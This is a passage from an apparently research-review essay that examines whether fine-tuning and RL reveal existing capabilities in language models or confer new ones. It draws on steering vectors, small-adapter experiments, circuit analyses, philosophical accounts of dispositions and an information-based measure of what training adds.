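The average over all three tests is about 76% for the RL-trained models, 8% for the distilled ones, and 20% for QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms.

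The average for RL obscures how the hybrids fell further behind the trained models as model size increased. On MATH500, the gap was 0.4 points at 0.5B, 3.4 at 1.5B, 11.9 at 7B and 14.0 at 32B. The highest percentages belong to the smallest models, which had gained least from RL. RL may have built something in the larger models that the vectors can't reproduce, or a dozen or so fixed vectors may be too crude for harder problems.

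The October 2025 version reported recovering up to 91% of the gap and made the broader claim that this was strong evidence about what models learn from RL, although none of its five reasoning models was trained with RL alone. The next table compares its GSM8K results with the revised ones.

| Trained model | Base score, 2025 | Base score, 2026 | Gap recovered, 2025 | Gap recovered, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
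| R1-Distill-1.5B | 83.8 | 74.0 | no gap | −3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 37.8 | 45.6 | 56% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 90.8 | 77.3 | 65% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 92.6 | 69.4 | 82% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.6 | 69.7 | 58% | 29% |

(In 2025 the smallest distilled model scored below its base model, so there was no gap to recover.)

Most of the evidence that distillation reuses the base model's mechanisms therefore disappeared in the revision, and the case that RL does so now depends on the ORZ models, which the first version didn't include. The method had also changed between versions in several ways. For example, the 2025 hybrids also used a general vector to capture overall style, such as writing in the first person.

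The fall in the 32-billion-parameter base model's score, from 92.6% to about 69%, is a problem for the new results as well. In the revised study, the base model and the hybrid saw only the bare question, while the trained models were also told to reason step by step. The researchers chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from the wording, but a better prompt might close some of the gap between the base and trained models. If the base score for ORZ-32B were 92.6%, the hybrid would have gained 2.9 of a possible 4.6 points, or 63% instead of 94%. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the study differ in other ways. If the bare prompt caused the low base score, that would support the view that the base model can do the problems, and it would be a reason to doubt that the gap measures what RL taught.

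### How much the trained model contributes

Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B pairs, where the full hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on average over GSM8K and MATH500. With a random category at each steered position, the hybrids recovered 20–28%. With random vectors of the same length, both hybrids did worse than their base models. Steering at random positions left the smaller hybrid slightly below its base model and cut recovery to 28% in the larger one.

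These controls show that using the right vector in the right place matters, but they can't show how much of the ability comes from the base model. In the full hybrid, the trained model's activations determine both where a vector is applied and which category it comes from. The trained model has processed the question and everything written so far, and it may have detected that the base model was about to make a mistake.

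The researchers reply that so few steered tokens, with only a handful of vectors, can't carry enough information to dictate correct answers. This reply isn't convincing, because a few tokens can account for nearly all of RL's benefit. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL. When the models read the same solutions, their next-token probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Inserting a small share of the RL model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gain from RL, and inserting a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the RL model's solutions eliminated it. The hybrid steers where the base and reasoning models disagree, which is probably where most of these decisive tokens are.

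The amount of information isn't that small either. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, the hybrid steers 30 of them, and there are 15 categories. The choice of categories can carry up to 30 × log₂ 15, or about 117 bits, and the choice of positions about 160 more. A five-digit answer takes only 17 bits. I doubt the vectors work as a secret code for answers, since the researchers trained them on thousands of unrelated problems and the base model would have to decode them. The trained model much more likely contributes judgement about things like when a result needs checking. That fits the researchers' theory, but it also means the base model lacked part of what makes a good reasoner.

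One way to find out would be to steer the 32-billion-parameter base model with ORZ-0.5B, a much weaker model that scores 47% on GSM8K. If the base model then scored above 90%, the ability would have to come mainly from the base model. Another way would be to choose the positions and categories with a simple classifier that uses only the base model's activations.

### Why the distilled models are harder to rebuild

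Venhoff and colleagues concede that the low recovery for distilled models could be due to poor vectors rather than new mechanisms. Their usage figures give some reason to suspect poor vectors. In the R1-Distill-14B hybrid, two categories, restating the problem and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for at least 99% of the steering on both GSM8K and MATH500, and the hybrid almost never used a vector for calculation. In the ORZ-7B hybrid, the most common category accounted for 29%.

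Separate evidence that distillation builds new connections comes from one of these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-Distill version. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. They had both models read the same reasoning texts, written by the distilled model. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over the texts in general. The most useful positions were 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

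The direction derived from the base model and the one derived from the distilled model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction to the distilled model made it backtrack much more, and the two were about equally effective. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

So the representation existed before training, but its effect on behaviour was new. In terms of the network with components A, B and C, training gave a later component a way to use something like A's existing output. This fits the failure of the R1-Distill-8B hybrid, because strengthening a signal in the base model won't produce a behaviour that the signal has no connection to.

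It is unclear what the direction represents. It doesn't simply encode the word "Wait", since that word's probability doesn't noticeably rise when the researchers translate the direction directly into tokens. The direction is present in much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward, Lin and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that work together. Steering with random noise also increased backtracking somewhat, though less than steering with the direction did.

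Their main measure counts the words "wait" and "hmm", so it could miss a base model that corrected itself in other words. They studied only one pair of models and present the result as proof that such a representation can exist, not as a full account of backtracking.

### Vectors that need no trained model

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) isn't open to the objection that a trained model is helping. The researchers froze all the weights of a base model, added one vector to the residual stream after each layer, and trained only those vectors by RL. Each vector is the same for every token of every problem. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the base model scored 0.6%, the vectors raised that to 73.8%, and RL on all the weights raised it to 78.9%, so the vectors recovered 94% of the gap. When trained and tested on the harder MATH problems,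 the vectors did better than full training in Qwen2.5-1.5B (51.4% against 44.5%) but worse in Llama-3.1-8B (22.1% against 27.4%).

Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model that scored 0.6% here, scored 51.9% in Venhoff and colleagues' study. Sinii and colleagues gave credit only for a correct answer inside a particular mark-up command, which the base model evidently seldom used, so the 0.6% understates its ability. Taking 51.9% as the base score would lower the gap recovered to about 81%. That is still high, and the result is more believable because most of the apparent gain no longer needs explaining.

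Sinii and colleagues infer that the reasoning skills existed beforehand, using the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. That assumption is too strong, because Gemma learned from a trained vector which city a code name stood for. But arithmetic word problems don't all depend on one missing fact, and a constant vector does no computation, so the steps of each solution must come from the frozen weights. This is better evidence of existing circuits than the hybrids provide.

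*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, by some of the same researchers, examines how these vectors work in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. The model averaged 14.3 over six tests when it sampled its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Vectors in every layer raised this to 42.9, close to the 43.8 from training all the weights. A vector in the last layer alone raised it to 29.4, closing about half of the gap.

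That last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised the base model's score by 10 to 11 points, more than a third of the whole gap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, picking the most probable token each time raised the untrained model from 11.7 to 21.5, while full training reached 26.4 with sampling. Choosing tokens less randomly therefore closed about two-thirds of that gap. Neither change teaches the models any mathematics, so the original scores clearly understated what they could already do.

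The best vectors in the middle layers each brought the Qwen model to about 40 on their own. Their effects spread through many later layers, and the researchers haven't worked out how they help. When an early vector's effect reaches a later layer, it points in a direction almost unrelated to the vector trained there, so RL can apparently produce the same improvement in one frozen model in several ways.

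*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that RL had switched an existing mechanism back on. Qwen3 models have one mode for long reasoning and another for direct answers. Training them by RL in the direct mode improves their scores, but also makes their answers longer and their activations more like those of the reasoning mode. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a small set of activation directions related to the reasoning mode. Resetting the RL-trained model's activations along these directions to their original values removed most of the gain. Giving the original model the RL-trained model's values along the same directions produced a considerable part of the gain. Scaling up the weight changes from RL moved the model's accuracy towards that of the original reasoning mode, but never beyond it. This is about as clear a case of RL revealing an existing mechanism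 as any in the literature, though an easy one, since the model's developers had already trained it to reason at length.

### Thirteen numbers, or ten million

The same logic applies to training a very small number of weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA until the whole update fitted in 26 bytes. Their method changes a weight matrix W to

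W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and represent its strongest directions, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share. Training can therefore only recombine directions already prominent in the weights.

With 13 such numbers, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 95%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which can't hold much of a method for solving word problems. Here too, the size of the gain depends on the base score. Elsewhere, the paper lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, a score taken from another study, and 13 numbers bring it to 91.8%. Averaged over six tests in that second set of experiments, 13 numbers gave 66% of the gain from full RL, and 196 gave 87%. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar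 problems in pretraining, which would make their abilities unusually easy to bring out.

SFT on the same budget did much worse, at 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The researchers suggest that this is because SFT makes the model learn everything in an example solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, while RL only makes it learn what goes along with a reward. If they are right, a distilled model may differ from its base in many ways that don't matter to its reasoning. This could also explain Venhoff and colleagues' contrast, since their vectors had to predict the distilled model's exact words, and most of their effect may have been on style.

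A larger but still small adapter can reproduce much of what distillation does. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, once by updating all its weights and once with LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible.

| Test | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | All weights | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
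| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Unlike a constant vector, this adapter has an effect that depends on the text. At each of the 448 matrices it modifies, it adds one direction to the output, in proportion to how far the input points in another. Each part therefore works rather like an extra neuron. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but in a model this size that can still be nearly 10 million, which leaves plenty of room for new connections.

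Many of the adapter's parts respond to recognisable things, such as mathematical symbols or the word "Wait". Removing the parts in the MLP layers hurt performance far more than removing those in the attention layers. But steering the model with the directions the researchers found took more than 50 times the normal strength to have a noticeable effect, and they call the results inconclusive. They also note that 1,000 examples may not teach everything a larger distillation would. The experiment shows that this kind of distillation can work through a small change, but not that the change only reuses existing functions.

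### Strengthening selected components

If a model already has the machinery for a task, it should be possible to improve its performance by finding the relevant components and training only those. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tried this with mathematical word problems. (Prakash also led the study of the boxes circuit.)

For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect solution from the model. They then gave the model longer and longer openings of the incorrect solution and let it finish each one by picking the most probable tokens. The pivotal token is the first one that makes the final answer wrong. In one problem, 6 girls in a class were absent, and the model could continue "6 girls were absent, but" with either "the", which led to the right answer, or "no", which led to a wrong one. If the model's usual answer was wrong, they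 looked instead for the token in the correct solution that made the answer right.

They then used the masking method from the boxes study to find attention heads and MLP neurons whose outputs, when doubled, favoured the better token, and trained only those components to prefer that token. The table gives accuracy on new versions of the problems. "All components" means the same training without the mask. The LoRA models were trained on ordinary solutions.

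| Model | Before | Selected components | Share selected | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 0.17% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 1.59% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 0.44% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 0.25% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Changing fewer than one component in 60 improved every model, with little effect on general knowledge tests. But training all the components worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from finding the pivotal tokens. The study also lacks a control using random sets of the same number of components.

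Even with that control, the training could have changed what the selected components compute, despite the word "amplification" in the title. A more direct test would use the mask and leave the weights unchanged. The researchers could keep the selected components' outputs doubled while the model solves new problems, and measure how much of the trained model's improvement this recovers.

The method also favours abilities that the model already has. It can find a pivotal token only if the model itself produces a correct solution, so problems that the model never solves are left out of the training data. All four models were already instruction-tuned, and three of them solved more than 70% of the problems before this training began.

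## What a mechanistic criterion for revealing would say

Under a mechanistic criterion, fine-tuning counts as revealing when an old mechanism underlies the improved behaviour. This criterion has at least four versions, and researchers usually don't say which one they are using. Some experiments count as revealing under one version but not another, which explains part of the dispute over whether fine-tuning builds anything new.

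### Four criteria

Every version needs a task and a range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, to take an example from Jain and colleagues, but only numbers that fit in 8 bits. Call the base model M₀ and the fine-tuned model M₁. Over the chosen inputs, fine-tuning reveals a capability if:

- (a) Components: the parts of M₁ that carry the behaviour are the parts that M₀ already used on these inputs. If C₀ is M₀'s circuit and F is accuracy, C₀'s share of the gain, [F₁(C₀) − F₀(C₀)] / [F₁ − F₀], should be close to 1.
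- (b) Steps: both models reach the answer through the same intermediate quantities in the same order, and changing one of those quantities inside either model has the same effect on the answer.
- (c) Wrapper: M₁ computes g(f(x)), where M₀ already computed f(x) at some layer, g is simple, and g(f(x)) is right across the whole range of inputs.
- (d) Small change: a small intervention on M₀, such as adding a constant vector, recovers most of the gap between the models.

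"Close to 1", "simple" and "small" each imply an unstated cutoff. A complicated enough g could also ignore f and do the whole task itself, so the wrapper and small-change criteria need a check, such as training the same kind of g on top of a network with random weights and confirming that it fails. Similarly, the intervention must not carry the answer into the base model, which is what happened when the value fetchers were patched from Goat into Llama.

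The table applies the criteria to five cases, with two versions of the counter task.

| Case | Components | Steps | Wrapper | Small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting b's, on strings with the shortcut | Yes | All but adding one | Yes | Not tested |
| Counting b's, on ordinary strings | Yes | Depends on the description | No | Not tested |
| Tracking objects in boxes | Less than half of the gain | Yes, roughly | No | Partly |
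| Arithmetic the base model mostly fails | Mostly, by count | Unknown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mathematical reasoning after RL | Unclear | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| Newly learned facts | Partly | Possibly, for retrieval | No | Only by supplying the fact |

The components criterion is the easiest to satisfy, especially in a small model. The compiled counter has so few heads that it could hardly learn to count b's without reusing a head that helped count a's.

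The wrapper criterion is the hardest to meet, because it excludes an old skill that has become more accurate. On the boxes task, no simple function could correct Llama's wrong answers without looking up the object again. The improvement must have happened within the lookup or before it, which meets the steps criterion but not the wrapper criterion.

A small change can work even when nobody knows the steps, so reasoning gets a "yes" in the last column because constant vectors recovered most of the gain from RL on school-level problems. The closest test for the boxes is running Llama with only the heads from a fine-tuned model's circuit switched on. This closed about 69% of the gap with Goat's heads and 19% with FLoat's.

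The steps criterion comes closest to what people usually mean when they say a model can already do something. It also takes the most work to test, because researchers have to identify the intermediate quantities in both models and then alter them.

### A new fact and an old way of retrieving it

A model must both store a new fact and retrieve it, and it can acquire these two abilities separately, so even newly learned facts may not be clear cases of conferring. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated the two by training Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, on invented countries and capitals.

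The first stage trained one copy of the model on facts written in five ways each, including questions and commands, and another copy on the same facts written only as statements. The second stage trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Given "The capital of X is", both copies produced the new capitals more than 99% of the time. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form that was new to both, the copy trained on five forms got 97.7% right and the statements-only copy got none. Quadrupling the second stage of training didn't help the statements-only copy.

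The successful copy had therefore learned how to retrieve the new facts before it learned them. The facts in its earlier training didn't have to be true. The model later retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from list entries when the first stage paired each country with the wrong capital, and 90.0% when the first stage covered currencies instead of capitals.

Jang and colleagues then added a single direction to the weaker copy's activations just before the answer, and the copy's accuracy on list entries rose from 0 to 92.1%. The direction was the same for every country, so it can't have contained the answers. By the small-change criterion, this copy already had the capability to answer in list form once it knew the facts, and fine-tuning it on list entries would only reveal that capability. The second stage of training conferred the facts.

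Old structure can also affect what a model does with new facts. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested whether models taught a new relation for some subjects extended it to others. The accuracy of a linear readout of the relevant old facts before fine-tuning predicted this better than whether the model could recall those facts. This result gives some support to Jain and colleagues' linear-readout definition, which otherwise looks rather arbitrary.

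### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin define capabilities without requiring any particular mechanism. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt and sampling method, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. They count a model as trying to do X, whether or not it has a mind, when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

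This clause excludes accidental success. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model may not have added anything. Harding and Sharadin would check by varying the question. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rephrasing the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. To assess a capability, they would ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that weren't attempts, and measure how often the rest were right.

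If we ignore accidental successes, the analysis splits a model's score into two parts:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

Suppose two base models each answer 5% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. One tries 5% of the time and always succeeds when it does, while the other always tries and succeeds 5% of the time. Fine-tuning could bring both to 90% by making the first model try more often and the second succeed more often, and on this account only the second would have gained a capability.

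Harding and Sharadin think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, mostly affects trying. It makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful but leaves it just as likely to succeed if it does. (They also warn that if a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, those attempts are weak evidence of a general ability.)

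The boxes task fits this division less neatly. Llama's answers were already attempts to name the right object, so arithmetic training must mainly have made those attempts succeed more often. Unless some prompt would have done the same for the original Llama, training had improved its ability. The steps criterion still allows us to attribute that improvement to an old mechanism, because it concerns the source of the reliability.

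An account based on success often needs no facts about mechanisms. If a prompt makes the base model succeed reliably, and the usual checks rule out luck and memorised answers, then the base model had the capability, whatever mechanism it uses. But some cases can't be settled from outputs alone. Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that finding the best explanation of an output may require intervening on a model's internal representations.

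Fine-tuning is another such case. Harding and Sharadin treat the base model and the fine-tuned model as two different models. The fine-tuned model's success is then evidence about the base model only if whatever produces that success was already in the base model. Comparing the two models' mechanisms would test this more directly than measuring the amount of training.

Mechanisms also matter when we decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts as background conditions. On their view, adding "To" to the end of a prompt, which helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B at mathematics, leaves the model unchanged. Training a vector in the last layer adds parameters and so creates a new model, even though the vector worked mostly by making the model begin its answers with "To". Researchers had to examine how the vector worked to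 learn that the two changes do much the same thing, because this doesn't follow from the definition of a model.

Harding and Sharadin raise another difficulty for their own view. Safety training might be so effective that no prompt can make a model try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can write hate speech. They suggest they could answer this by requiring that some action the model is reasonably likely to take would lead to success. On a mechanistic account, we could say that the mechanism is intact but no prompt activates it. That description is more useful to anyone deciding whether to publish the weights, because other people can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it.

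### Triggering a capability or changing its basis

Philosophers have long had a similar argument about dispositions, such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls the properties that would cause it to shatter if struck the causal basis of its fragility. These presumably involve its molecular structure. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, start from a similar view, that a thing's structural features ground its dispositions, and then consider which kinds of dispositions AI systems can have. In a language model, the causal basis of a capability would be a mechanism in the weights.

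Success after fine-tuning does not show that the base model already had a capability, because the fine-tuning may have installed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a thought experiment by C. B. Martin in which a dead wire is connected to a device called an electro-fink. The device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead until then. Similarly, training a random network to play chess installs the ability that the training is supposed to test for.

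In simplified form, David Lewis's proposed repair is that an object has a disposition only if it has some intrinsic property B that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the stimulus came and the object kept B. The dead wire has no such property before the device acts.

This suggests an experiment on models in which researchers freeze the suspected mechanism during fine-tuning, see whether the model still improves, and then check whether ablating the mechanism removes the improvement. Sinii and colleagues did something close to the first part when they froze all of a base model's weights and trained only constant vectors. This preserved whatever mechanism the base model had but didn't identify it.

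The same literature has examples that match other kinds of fine-tuning. Packing material stops a glass from breaking without changing the glass, and refusal training may work similarly. If so, fine-tuning that undoes refusal training reveals a capability the model already had. Tempering a glass does change its structure, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that this changes its dispositions.

Lewis also imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears the sound and comes to tear the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile. Experiments in which a trained model decides when to steer a base model could mislead in a similar way, since some of the success may come from outside the base model.

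Not everyone accepts that dispositions have to be intrinsic. Choi and Gundersen argue that the wire really is live while the device is connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from wide ones, which also depend on its surroundings. A base model may lack a narrow ability to do something dangerous but still have a wide one if someone can fine-tune it. A mechanistic criterion concerns narrow abilities, so a developer who publishes weights can't rely on it alone.

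Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, prove for very simple transformers that fine-tuning can make a question format trigger features that pretraining built for particular relations. Fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it has to cover enough of the patterns through which pretraining encoded them.

But fine-tuning can't always trigger information that is in the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports on models that had memorised biographies almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models still answered almost no questions about the other half, whatever the fine-tuning settings. Varying the biographies during pretraining helped the models answer these questions.

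### Every model reuses generic parts

A transformer uses many of the same parts for nearly everything it does, so almost any fine-tuning will reuse some of them. If reuse were enough to count as revealing a capability, almost all fine-tuning would qualify, and we would have the same problem with mechanisms as with the random network that can "already" play chess. The overlap between GPT-2 Medium's circuits for names and colours makes this a serious worry. Less similar tasks share fewer parts, but fine-tuning on a task could still reuse parts the model uses for a similar one.

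One answer is to check what the reused parts did before fine-tuning. A language model that learns chess will probably reuse heads that copy earlier moves. But if nothing in the base model tracked the board or worked out which moves were legal, the base model lacked the steps that matter, however many of its heads are reused. This objection therefore defeats the components criterion, unless researchers subtract the overlap with other tasks, but it does not defeat the steps criterion.

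Generic parts can also be enough for a capability. The boxes task needs little more than matching a label and looking up an item in a list. If a model's general lookup machinery can do that, then the model can do the boxes task, even if the machinery isn't exclusive to boxes.

### Old parts in a new combination

A base model may have a mechanism for f and another for g but no way to pass the output of g to f. A criterion that checks each mechanism separately would wrongly classify the model as already able to compute f(g(x)).

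The evidence suggests that combining skills is partly a separate skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while RL on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. In Countdown, Park and colleagues found that models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones. Even at the same depth, expressions that nested to the right remained unreliable. If learning the operations were enough to combine them, the shape of the expression should matter much less.

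Qu deals with this by replacing the two-way choice with three cases. If a base model can perform the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions, post-training can amplify them. If it can perform the steps but almost never produces a whole solution, it is "composition-limited". If it can't perform the steps, it is "acquisition-limited". Qu's measurements are behavioural, but a mechanistic criterion could make the same distinction by counting a combination as old only if the base model already had the connections between the parts as well as the parts themselves.

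Written reasoning complicates this, because the text itself can connect the two functions. If prompting the base model to continue is enough to make it apply the second function, the combination was already available. If no prompt works but training does, training has added a new way of combining existing parts, and neither "revealed" nor "conferred" alone fully describes the change.

### One capability, several mechanisms

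Some things are fragile because they have an irregular atomic structure, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. The philosophers Prior, Pargetter and Jackson concluded that fragility can't be identical to any one of these properties. In Prior and Jackson's version of the view, to be fragile is to have some property or other that makes a thing break when struck.

The same is true of capabilities, which is a problem for a criterion that requires the same mechanism before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a base model adds reliably by one method, and fine-tuning replaces it with another. The mechanism is new, but fine-tuning didn't give the model the ability to add, because the base model could already do it.

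Real cases come close to this, such as the Countdown circuit after Qwen was converted to a diffusion model, and the compiled model that still answered accurately after fine-tuning had broken its original sorting step.

To tell revealing from conferring, researchers need to ask separately whether the base model had any mechanism good enough for the task and whether the fine-tuned model uses that mechanism. Fine-tuning confers a capability only if the base model had no adequate mechanism. Finding the old mechanism at work after fine-tuning is good evidence of revealing, but finding a different one isn't enough to show conferring. Conferring is much harder to establish, because researchers have to search the base model for mechanisms they may not know how to recognise, and a failed search could mean only that they looked for the wrong thing.

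### How finely to describe a mechanism

Two mechanisms can look the same in a rough description but different in a detailed one. In both the names and colours tasks, GPT-2 Medium detects a repeated word and uses the repetition to determine what to copy. But later heads use the repetition to exclude a name in the first task and to help select the colour to copy in the second.

Different heads supply these signals. When Merullo and colleagues blocked attention to the question in the heads that gather information about it, accuracy on colours fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

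A critic could say that whether fine-tuning reveals an existing mechanism or builds a new one depends only on which description of the mechanism a researcher prefers. Any two transformers use the same mechanism if the description is vague enough, because they both multiply matrices, but a single training step produces a new mechanism if the description includes the exact value of every weight.

We can choose between descriptions of a mechanism by checking their predictions. In the ordinary version of the counter task, we could say that before fine-tuning the model had a mechanism for counting any letter, in which case learning to count b's would be revealing, or that it had a mechanism for counting a's. The first description predicts that the model could already count b's. But Jain and colleagues' grammar model usually got questions about b's wrong when it had seen few of them. Unless something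 was blocking a working counter, the first description was too general for that model.

Researchers can apply the same rule elsewhere by choosing the coarsest description that still predicts where the base model succeeds and fails, and how it responds when they change its internal signals. For the boxes task, "finds the position, then fetches the object" may not be detailed enough, because it leaves out the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. If arithmetic training changed the balance among the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, the fine-tuned model would be using a new mixture of existing retrieval mechanisms.

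Fixing the description before fine-tuning, as Qu proposes to do when dividing solutions into steps, would prevent researchers from choosing it to suit the result. Even then, two descriptions may predict every available experiment equally well but imply different answers about whether the mechanism is the same. In that case, fine-tuning revealed the capability under one description but not under the other.

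## Whether the criterion can replace cutoffs on data and compute

An alternative to a test based on mechanisms is a simple limit on training, such as 1,000 examples or 1% of pretraining compute. Two evaluators with the same training logs will reach the same verdict under such a limit, without having to interpret anything. The limit also gives a developer some idea of how much data or compute someone else would need to bring out a dangerous behaviour once the weights are public.

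### Limits on examples and compute

The number of examples and the amount of compute are poor measures of how much a model has learned, though. A thousand copies of one example count as a thousand examples, and a hundred examples that specialists spent months writing count the same as a hundred copied from a web forum. Training on random labels can use any amount of data and compute without teaching the model anything that holds for new inputs.

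Compute also depends on the size of the model. Training on the same hundred examples takes about 100 times as much compute in a model with 100 times as many parameters. Setting the limit as a share of pretraining compute deals with this but creates another problem. If one pretraining run uses 1,000 times as much compute as another, 1% of the larger run is enough to train the smaller model from scratch ten times. Under a 1% limit, fine-tuning the larger model with that much compute would still count as revealing.

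### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway and colleagues count information instead. A model's loss on an example, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave the right answer. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/16 costs four. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up how much worse the model did on each example, just before training on it, than the finished model does on new ones:

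EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)].

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights before it trains on example i, ℓ is its loss on that example, θ* is the final weights, and L_test is the average loss on held-out examples. The table shows the calculation for two invented training runs with four examples each.

| Run | Losses before each update | Sum | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 5.6 − 4 × 0.5 = 3.6 bits |
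| Slow | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 bits |

Both models start with a loss of 4 bits and finish at 0.5, so tests before and after training would find no difference between them. But the fast model learned nearly everything from one example, and its EDL is less than half the other model's.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the base model. Alice knows the right answers and Bob knows only the questions. She sends him the answers one by one, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model assigns higher probability, and after each one they both train their copies in the same way. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses. Encoding new answers would take some bits even with the finished model, so EDL subtracts that part. The remainder is the information that training turned into better predictions.

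This solves the problem of random labels. If each label is a coin toss, it takes one bit to encode before training, and test loss stays at one bit afterwards, so EDL is zero however long training lasts. The measure also explains how one example can be enough. A base model might reply to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single worked example can show which kind of reply the task calls for, and the model can already give that kind of reply.

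The total still needs a cutoff, but Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. When fine-tuning brings out an old capability, each further example adds less, so the figure falls from the start. When it teaches a new one, the figure may rise first. A task made up of ten equally common concepts, for instance, takes about 29 random examples on average before the model has seen them all, and until then it can't handle the whole task. (Learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.)

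*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to science questions. When a model already had the capability, a few bits in one example were often enough to bring out a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The best evidence that EDL tracks earlier knowledge comes from experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, in which researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication and so knew what the models had learned. After this training, a task that had looked like teaching looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

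Donoway and colleagues also found that LoRA began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter when the capability was latent, but only above one bit per parameter when it was new. For an adapter with 65,000 parameters, that is roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for a latent capability and more than 65,000 for a new one. They don't yet have a theory that explains these values.

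EDL has three acknowledged limits. It depends on the training algorithm, so a lower learning rate could turn the fast run in the table into the slow one, even with the same base model. The analysis covers SFT but not RL. EDL also doesn't show how a model improved. Teaching a related skill first might build the target mechanism itself, or only parts that make it easier to build later.

### What the base model can reach

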